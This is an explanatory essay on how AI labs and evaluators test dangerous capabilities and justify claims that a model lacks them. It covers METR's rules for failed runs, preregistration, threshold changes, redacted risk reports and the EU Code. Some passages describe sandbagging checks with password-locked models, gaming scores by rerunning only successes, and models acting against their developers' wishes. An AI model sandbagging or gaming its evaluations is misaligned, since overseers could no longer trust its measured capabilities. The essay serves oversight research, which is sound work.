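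*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a working example from ordinary AI research, a search for rules about when a model can safely stop reasoning early. The researchers chose their rules on one part of the data, recorded a hash of the chosen set, and only then ran the final tests. They had promised to keep their three pass marks whatever happened, and when no rule met the most conservative one, they reported that as the finding. However, they kept the hash in their own repository, so outsiders have to trust its date.

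An independent service can record when a plan was registered. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal for a tool that does this, says the tool proves that the pass mark was set before the result, not that the result is correct. A team could still register ten plans and later reveal only the one that suited it, so a public register would need to show how many plans a team had filed for each model.

The tool's developer also read 29 case studies from a Singaporean programme for testing AI products, and could work out the rule for passing or failing in only three. The developer is raising money to solve this problem and so has a reason to exaggerate it, but poor documentation is common elsewhere too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation it looked for. Its framework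 includes preregistration but leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out how an evaluation team could use such a system. The team defines its goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan and registers it publicly or privately. It then collects and analyses the data and files a final report that explains every departure from the plan. The team can change the plan, for example after a pilot test. Carro and colleagues also think that red-teaming should estimate how likely and how serious problems are, rather than find as many as possible. A plan matters more for this purpose, because an estimate depends on how the team searched, while a working exploit shows that a problem exists however the team found it.

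### METR's rules for failed runs

The hardest part of planning a capability test is deciding what to do when the model fails for a trivial reason. In 2024, METR published guidelines that cover this in detail. They are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all of that work.

The testers start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available, with at least a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best. They then run the model on a set of development tasks, read the failures and sort them into three kinds.

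| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on almost any task | A refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix exists, and the model may be unable to learn the skill | Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
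| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might do harm on others | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

The testers keep improving the set-up on the development tasks until they have dealt with every spurious failure they found. They must also have addressed all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important ones. They run the test tasks only after this. At this stage they may still repair spurious failures, but not real ones.

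Suppose a model makes 200 attempts in the final test, with 4 successes, 26 spurious failures and 170 real failures. The raw score is 2%. If the testers count all the spurious failures as successes, the score is 15%. If the threshold is 20%, they can stop, because even the highest possible score is below it. If the threshold is 10%, they have to fix the faults and rerun the 26 attempts. If two of those succeed, the final score is 3%.

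Testers have a lot of discretion over reruns, and METR's rule is that they should not use it to lower the total score. If the score is significantly lower after testers have removed or redone some runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming. For example, a model with a true success rate of 10% will succeed about 5 times in 50 attempts. If a team finds something suspicious about each success and reruns only those five, the reruns will produce half a success on average, and the score will fall from 10% to 1%. This could hide a dangerous ability. Rerunning only the 45 failures would also distort the score, raising it to about 19%, but would not hide the ability.

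Testers do have to exclude some successes, such as those where the model copied the answer from a website, but METR asks for stronger grounds in these cases. Testers may change a task and rerun it if the code has a clear bug, or if people who try it again find it much easier than before. They can exclude a task because the model memorised the answer only if they have specific evidence, such as long stretches copied from a published solution, rather than just a surprisingly high score.

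Afterwards, the testers write down why each imperfect run in the final test fell short, so that an outside reviewer can check their classifications against the transcripts. They also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR recommends applying the whole procedure to a familiar model to see whether the score is sensible, and suggests testing it on a password-locked model as a further check.

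#### Where the categories become unclear

METR counts giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. The open-weight models that stopped early on bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine failed in this way. Under METR's rules, testers who noticed this would have had to fix the problem and rerun the tasks, and the models would probably then have achieved full code execution at least once.

But Kang and colleagues had to do more than remind the models to continue before the stalling was fully fixed. A less patient team could have stopped at the reminder, seen the models stall again and recorded the stall as a real failure. An outside reviewer can check that each failure has a reasonable explanation, but may not think of the missing fix either.

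METR called its recommendations informed guesses. When it wrote the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups. It described the wider protocol containing the guidelines as version 0.1 and planned to improve it. METR's more recent time-horizon evaluations keep the central idea of making adjustments on a small set of tasks and doing the final runs on a separate set.

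### What governments recommend

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has for its own teams. Researchers are told to choose a baseline for comparison, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot and keep test data out of development. The checklist also covers fixing glaring failures and trying all the known prompting techniques. Researchers report what didn't work as well as what did, partly so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI treats the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which leaves researchers free to try something new.

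The US standards agency, NIST, published a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft deals only with automated benchmarks and covers defining objectives, running the evaluation and reporting results. The draft recommends documenting settings, tracking results and qualifying claims, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, objects that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because one run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time.

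In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that builds on NIST's draft and AISI's work. It recommends dividing the tasks into three groups that don't overlap:

- an exploratory set of two to five tasks, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set with 70% to 80% of the tasks, for improving prompts and settings
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%, which testers don't look at until they have finished tuning

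According to the network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning on the same tasks that produce the final score. It also wants evaluators to log every iteration, including what they changed, why, and how the result changed.

These proportions work better for measuring an ability than for showing its absence. With a 40-task benchmark, a team might explore with 3 tasks, tune on 28 and keep 9 for the final score. If the model tries each of those 9 once and fails them all, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still 28%. The network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. A claim of absence also depends on the size of the evaluation set, so the team would need many more tasks.

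Held-out tasks protect mainly against scores that are too high. METR saw little urgency in keeping test tasks secret from developers, because a developer who wants a low score can get one through poor elicitation without knowing the tasks. Testers should still report a genuine exploit even if the model wrote it only for a tuning task.

The network describes preregistration as best practice, but only in its list of definitions. The list defines it as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before the testers begin setting up the model. Reviewing a draft report early is useful because the team has to decide what it would write about a score of 5% or 25% before it knows which it will get.

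The guidance leaves out most of the work behind claims about dangerous capabilities, including red-teaming of safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need specialist knowledge, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers evaluators to METR's protocol and NIST's draft, among others, for the additional problems agents raise. For studies with human participants, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends registering the grounds for exclusion and having someone review possible violations without knowing which group a participant was in. A capability team could similarly have a reviewer sort failed runs without knowing how close the model is to the threshold.

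### Can a plan leave the search open?

A team can preregister a bad elicitation procedure and follow it exactly. If Meta's researchers had preregistered their 2024 hacking test, with one fixed prompt and no tools, they would have recorded the same misleadingly low scores, and the registration would have made their conclusion look more trustworthy. Attackers don't have to follow the procedure and can keep adapting long after the test ends.

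One reply is that testers need to fix only a minimum amount of effort, a stopping rule and a rule about which changes they may make in advance, and can leave the rest to the red team's judgement. The red team could then invent a scaffold that nobody had thought of when writing the plan, as long as it recorded the change and tested the result on new tasks.

The minimum effort is the easiest of these to write down, but also the easiest to satisfy without achieving anything. A team could spend 500 hours rewording a prompt when the model needs a debugger. So the plan should also name some methods the team has to try and require the team to demonstrate its competence, for example by recovering the ability of a password-locked model.

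Deciding when to stop is harder. Suppose each new idea has a 5% chance of revealing the ability. Ten ideas in a row will fail 60% of the time, so a team that gives up after ten failures will usually miss it. The chance of missing it falls below 5% only after 59 ideas. Real ideas vary in quality, and nobody knows their chances of success, so a stopping rule can't show that the search is complete. But it does prevent the team from giving up at a convenient moment. The plan can also require the team to call the result inconclusive if time runs out while scores are still rising.

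The rule could allow the team to make any change intended to raise the score, but require any change likely to lower it to be in the original plan or rest on specific evidence. This follows METR's approach to reruns. Some scores will rise by luck and cause false alarms, though a final test on held-out tasks should prevent most of these. A developer might still consider the rule unfair, but it is asking others to rely on its claim that the model lacks the capability.

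A plan also stays useful longer if it fixes rules instead of numbers. METR's 2024 protocol set the token budget for a task at no less than twice the cost of paying a human to do it. For an eight-hour task at $100 an hour, the minimum is $1,600, more than 26 times the cost of the most expensive attempt in AISI's tests with 50 million tokens. A fixed number of tokens chosen in the same year would probably seem too low now.

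No plan can include methods invented after the test, so a claim that a model lacks a capability needs an expiry date. AISI tests a model again after significant outside developments, such as a new agent framework or a new way of bringing out capabilities. A developer could commit to retesting after the same kinds of developments.

METR recommended that developers pause and build better tests when a model crosses an early threshold, instead of immediately taking expensive precautions. It recognised that developers might design the new tests to produce the result they want, so it called for independent experts to scrutinise them. Setting an expiry date for a test has the same weakness if the developer alone chooses the replacement.

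The reply therefore answers part of the objection. A partly open plan can show that the team made the effort it promised and didn't discard inconvenient results. It can also support a claim that no specification within a stated amount of effort brings out the ability. But if the team lacks skill or imagination, the plan will show only that it searched for ten days, not what a better team would have found.

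### A sample protocol

This invented plan uses a text-based escape game as a harmless stand-in for a long attack. The player reads notes, solves puzzles and types commands to open ten locked doors in order. A program can generate as many different games as the testers need.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | With tools and computing that a skilled hobbyist could afford, the model wins fewer than 5% of new games |
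| Model | One named checkpoint that doesn't refuse, and a copy that the team may fine-tune |
| Games | 4 for exploring, 60 for tuning, 124 for the final test and 124 in reserve. Someone outside the team keeps the last two sets |
| Minimum search | Two people work for ten days. They try at least three scaffolds and one fine-tuned version, and read every failed run |
| End of search | The team stops after it has tackled the five commonest causes of failure and then gone five days without progress. If scores are still rising after 30 days, it makes no absence claim |
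| Prompt and tools | The team may change them during the search. It records the exact versions before the final test |
| Budget | $50 per attempt. If more than 10% of tuning runs reach the limit, the team doubles it |
| Controls | A model known to be good at these games wins at least 10 of 20 with the same tools, and the team recovers the ability of a password-locked model |
| Grader | A program checks whether the last door is open. Before the test, it must accept 20 correct solutions |
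| Failed runs | A reviewer who doesn't know the total sorts them. The team fixes and reruns spurious failures, or counts them as wins |
| Wins | Every win counts unless two reviewers find specific evidence of cheating or a bug. The team then closes the loophole and reruns the game |
| Decision | With 0, 1 or 2 wins in 124 games, the team reports a rate below 5% for the best set-up it found. With 3 or more, it doesn't |
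| Later ideas | The team tests a better set-up on the reserve games and reports both results. The claim stands only if both pass |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if a new public tool wins more of the tuning games |
| Record | The team registers a hash of this plan before the search, logs every change, and publishes the plan and log with the result |

The number 124 comes from the same calculation used for the rules that allow a few successes at a 1% threshold. A model that wins exactly 5% of games has just under a 5% chance of passing by winning two or fewer out of 124. A model that wins 1% has an 87% chance of passing. The model plays each game only once, to keep the attempts as independent as possible. At $50 each, the final attempts would cost at most $6,200, but the limit could double, and the search would cost more in staff time.

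Suppose the model wins one of the 124 games and, in six others, stops to ask the user for a hint, though no user is present. Under METR's guidelines, this is a spurious failure. The team can't yet claim a rate below 5%, because counting all six as wins would bring the total to seven. The team adds a sentence telling the model that nobody will answer and reruns the six games. If the model wins one of them, the total is two and the claim stands. If it wins two, the total is three and the claim fails, and the team can't save it by dismissing the original win as a fluke.

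## Have published absence claims been well supported?

The escape-game plan's final test uses escape games, the same kind of task its claim is about. A developer that claims its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon has to infer this from results on safe stand-in tasks, which requires further assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list these assumptions in *Declare and Justify* and argue that regulators should make developers state and defend each one.

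### From a failed test to an absence claim

Testers can only test for threats they have thought of. Even a perfect hacking test doesn't measure whether a model can manipulate people. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that is also trained on genomic data and notices biological threats people have missed.

The stand-in task must also be one that any model able to do the harm could do. Suppose testers use exploit-writing as a stand-in for breaking into a company. A model that can't write exploits, but can write a message that persuades an employee to hand over a password, will fail the test and still get in. Barnett and Thiergart think that for misuse by people, testers could justify assuming the task is necessary if the testers understand the attack as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify that assumption for a model acting on its own, which might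 take a route no human would.

Elicitation must also be adequate, and in Meta's 2024 hacking test it was not. Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn from material in the prompt, so a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in testing might pick up what it lacks while attempting the actual task. Such narrow failures are therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than they seem.

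The last group of assumptions concerns the future. Developers usually watch for precursors, which are simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor comes first and the developer runs a test before the dangerous ability follows. If models take six months to get from one to the other and the developer tests every four months, at least one test will fall in the gap. If progress becomes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to three months, and a quarter of the time no test will fall in it. A single improvement in training could also produce both abilities at once, leaving no gap.

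Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions with a justification for each, and outside experts to review them. They want development to stop if the justifications are inadequate. They also say that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions about future models, so a regulator who applied this rule strictly would have to halt frontier development now. Barnett and Thiergart may well accept that, but most governments wouldn't. A published list of assumptions and justifications would be useful even without the halt, and it would take a developer very little effort to write.

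### The 2025 critique

Developers' reports in 2025 rarely contained anything like such a list. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models weren't too dangerous. It mainly criticizes the companies for publishing scores, often high ones, without explaining why these scores indicated safety or what result would have changed their conclusion.

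OpenAI tested its o3 model on four sets of biology questions. On one, scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly measure further improvement. On the others, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them at its High threshold. It didn't explain how it knew that o3 hadn't reached that threshold.

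OpenAI could have replied that knowing the right answers falls well short of being able to grow a virus, and the later laboratory trial with beginners gives that reply some support. But the reply would have justified ignoring the scores, not relying on them. If a task is necessary but not sufficient for causing a harm, only failing it shows that a model can't cause the harm, so OpenAI needed another argument once o3 had passed.

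Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons had a different weakness. The company repeatedly observed that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might have the dangerous capability, so a somewhat weaker model might have it too. AI Lab Watch also noticed that Anthropic had earlier described one biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, as saturated and no longer valid for ruling a capability out. Anthropic didn't repeat this warning in the Claude 4 report.

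OpenAI based its claim about hacking on its models' inability to "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. One of its systems, Deep Research, scored 70%, and OpenAI didn't state what score would be sufficient. Google DeepMind didn't state its threshold either, although AI Lab Watch accepts that DeepMind's models scored low enough on hacking to suggest safety.

Anthropic did defend its assumption that consistent success on a certain kind of exploit challenge was probably a minimum requirement for meaningful help with cyberattacks. It argued that real systems are more complex and change quickly. Barnett and Thiergart ask for this kind of statement. Because Anthropic gave its reasoning, a reader can dispute it, for example by pointing to attacks that start with a stolen password.

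AI Lab Watch's second complaint is weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why. On its one test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

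These examples can't show how common the problem is, because AI Lab Watch acknowledges that it picked them for being bad. They also don't show that the companies' conclusions were false. AI Lab Watch thinks Meta was right that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities in 2024, even though Meta's reasoning was wrong.

### The companies' reasons

Developers have some good reasons for publishing less than critics want. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it removes text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the full version, and Anthropic asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate.

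Publishing the prompts and answers from a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, which is a strong reason to withhold them. The same concern is a weak reason to withhold the pass mark, because nobody could build a weapon from knowing that a score of 60% would have changed a company's conclusion.

Cost is a better excuse for shallow testing than for failing to explain the results. AI Lab Watch concedes that improving elicitation and adding real accountability would be costly, but thinks explaining the results should be easy. Some tests are expensive even for specialists. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. METR would have had to develop more hard tasks to find the limit by testing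 alone.

Companies can also point to safety margins. If the threshold is well below the level at which serious harm becomes likely, modestly underestimating a model's capability does no damage. Barnett and Thiergart offer some support for the related point that, as long as models are weaker than human experts, sophisticated attackers may prefer to do the work themselves rather than spend months on elicitation. But this gives little reassurance about beginners, or about attacks that become possible only when a model automates them at scale. A margin can also justify a claim only if the developer says how large it is, and the differences in RE-Bench scores suggest that it may have to be very large.

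Disclosure has since improved in some respects. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it didn't have to. However, he still has to presume that the company isn't leaving out the worst.

Developers still disclose their elicitation methods unevenly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed. Its examples of good disclosure include flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores in tests related to weapons. These details give some information about the budget, but they don't show whether a better scaffold would have raised the score or how often the grader rejected correct answers.

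### From "below the threshold" to "cannot rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the dangerous capability, though it had not concluded that the model had it. This put the burden of proof on whoever claims the capability is absent, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's statistical test does.

Developers have since made several statements that stop short of a plain denial.

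| Date | Subject | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, biology | "On the cusp", but below High |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, biological weapons | Can't clearly rule the capability out |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, hacking | Below High, but later models soon won't be |
| August 2026 | Astra, hacking | Can't rule out Critical |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's own research | Faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
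| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2, AI research | Threshold not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |

Developers still make some absence claims. OpenAI makes one about GPT-5.6 and AI self-improvement, and Anthropic makes one about Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons. These claims concern more advanced abilities than those developers denied in early 2025. OpenAI no longer claims that its best models are below High in hacking, since it released GPT-6 Astra as a Critical model.

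A claim can also survive because the threshold changes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once applied to any AI able to "significantly help" would-be attackers, but now applies only to AI able to "functionally substitute" for hard-to-find experts. Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. It could hardly have made the same claim under the old wording.

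One argument for the new wording is that "significantly help" is vague, and a good textbook might meet that standard. But a reader who knew only that the models were below the threshold would probably take this as evidence about the models, without realizing that the definition had also changed. If a developer has to change a threshold after seeing what its models can do, it could report the result under both versions.

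### METR and the factor of two

METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research show that a conclusion can be right but poorly supported. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people at the company used Opus 4.6.

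METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic's argument dealt with full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced researchers. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But by the time of the review, METR had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field, so METR agreed that the risk was very low.

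By August, Anthropic's evidence had weakened in another way. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in a threshold. According to the summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI also has to be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

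METR read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with the public version's.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

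The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would probably have imagined something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The low-risk conclusion held up better than the absence claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

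#### How firm is the estimate?

METR's broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on the same day and draws on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

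Part of the evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Varying this one analytic choice, as in a small multiverse analysis, therefore moved the estimate over a wider range than the published interval.

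The choice of models also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic released its first Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can include those models, so an outsider using only public data could honestly reach the more reassuring conclusion.

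Analysts also have to decide what to measure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, shows that such a figure could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, so doubling the total would require better methods to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. In her simple model, finding those methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. The rate of finding them therefore rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase four to nine times. She puts the increase needed today nearer ten times, because new ideas get harder to find.

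Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but defended the redactions as commercially necessary.

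METR has some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The terms of its work have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a company with a veto could block an unfavourable review without readers knowing.

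Five days after METR's November reports, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's filing for its stock market listing, in which Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the announcement reflects the company's expectations. Anyone who read only the system card would have missed the announcement, which was the more important statement.

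### What the EU requires

The quality of these tests is also a legal matter in the European Union, where the AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply with those rules, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats model evaluations as integral to assessing risk throughout a model's life.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the chapter's third appendix requires companies that sign the Code to use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation has to match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The summary mentions measures such as changes to computing budgets, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. A test like Meta's, with one prompt and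 no tools, would fall far short of these requirements.

As an exception, the chapter lets a signatory use a less advanced method if it is enough to show that systemic risk can be "conclusively ruled out". This makes sense for a small model that plainly can't do anything dangerous. For a frontier model, the reasoning risks being circular, because a weak test can itself make a capability look absent.

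The Code is voluntary, as CSET explains, but the law behind it is binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers who don't follow the Code may show compliance in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement scheduled to start a year later. From that date, the European Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order its recall. How strict the rules turn out to be will depend largely on what the Commission accepts as state of the art, which changes whenever someone publishes a better scaffold.

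### When a test can't rule a capability out

A developer in this position can act as if the model had the capability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. If the precaution proves unnecessary, the developer has spent money and its filters may have blocked some biologists' harmless questions. That is usually better than releasing a dangerous model without protection.

But the argument for safety now rests on the safeguards, and these can fail too. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. According to The Next Web, 133 million contractor chats ran with the bioweapon filters off. As a result, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Claims that safeguards stop anyone from getting dangerous help from a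 model need as much testing as claims that the model lacks the capability to provide it.

If the test was the weak part of an absence claim, the natural response is more testing, since a harder benchmark might rule out a capability that a saturated one can't. But testers have to write harder tasks faster than models learn to solve them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When METR couldn't find an upper limit for Mythos 5, it turned to other evidence, including the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This claim is weaker than ruling the capability out, and more transparent about its basis.

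Some arguments for low risk don't depend on the model lacking the dangerous capability. METR could accept that the risk in July was low while thinking that the early-warning threshold might already have been crossed. If the concern is that a model might act against its developer's wishes, the developer could argue that it has no inclination to. Barnett and Thiergart are pessimistic about this argument because testers can't reliably measure a model's inclinations, and good behaviour during a test may not carry over to other situations.

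If none of these arguments is good enough, the developer can delay the release or stop training. Delaying the release doesn't help if the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model. By the time the public reads a system card, staff may already have been using the model to build the next one.
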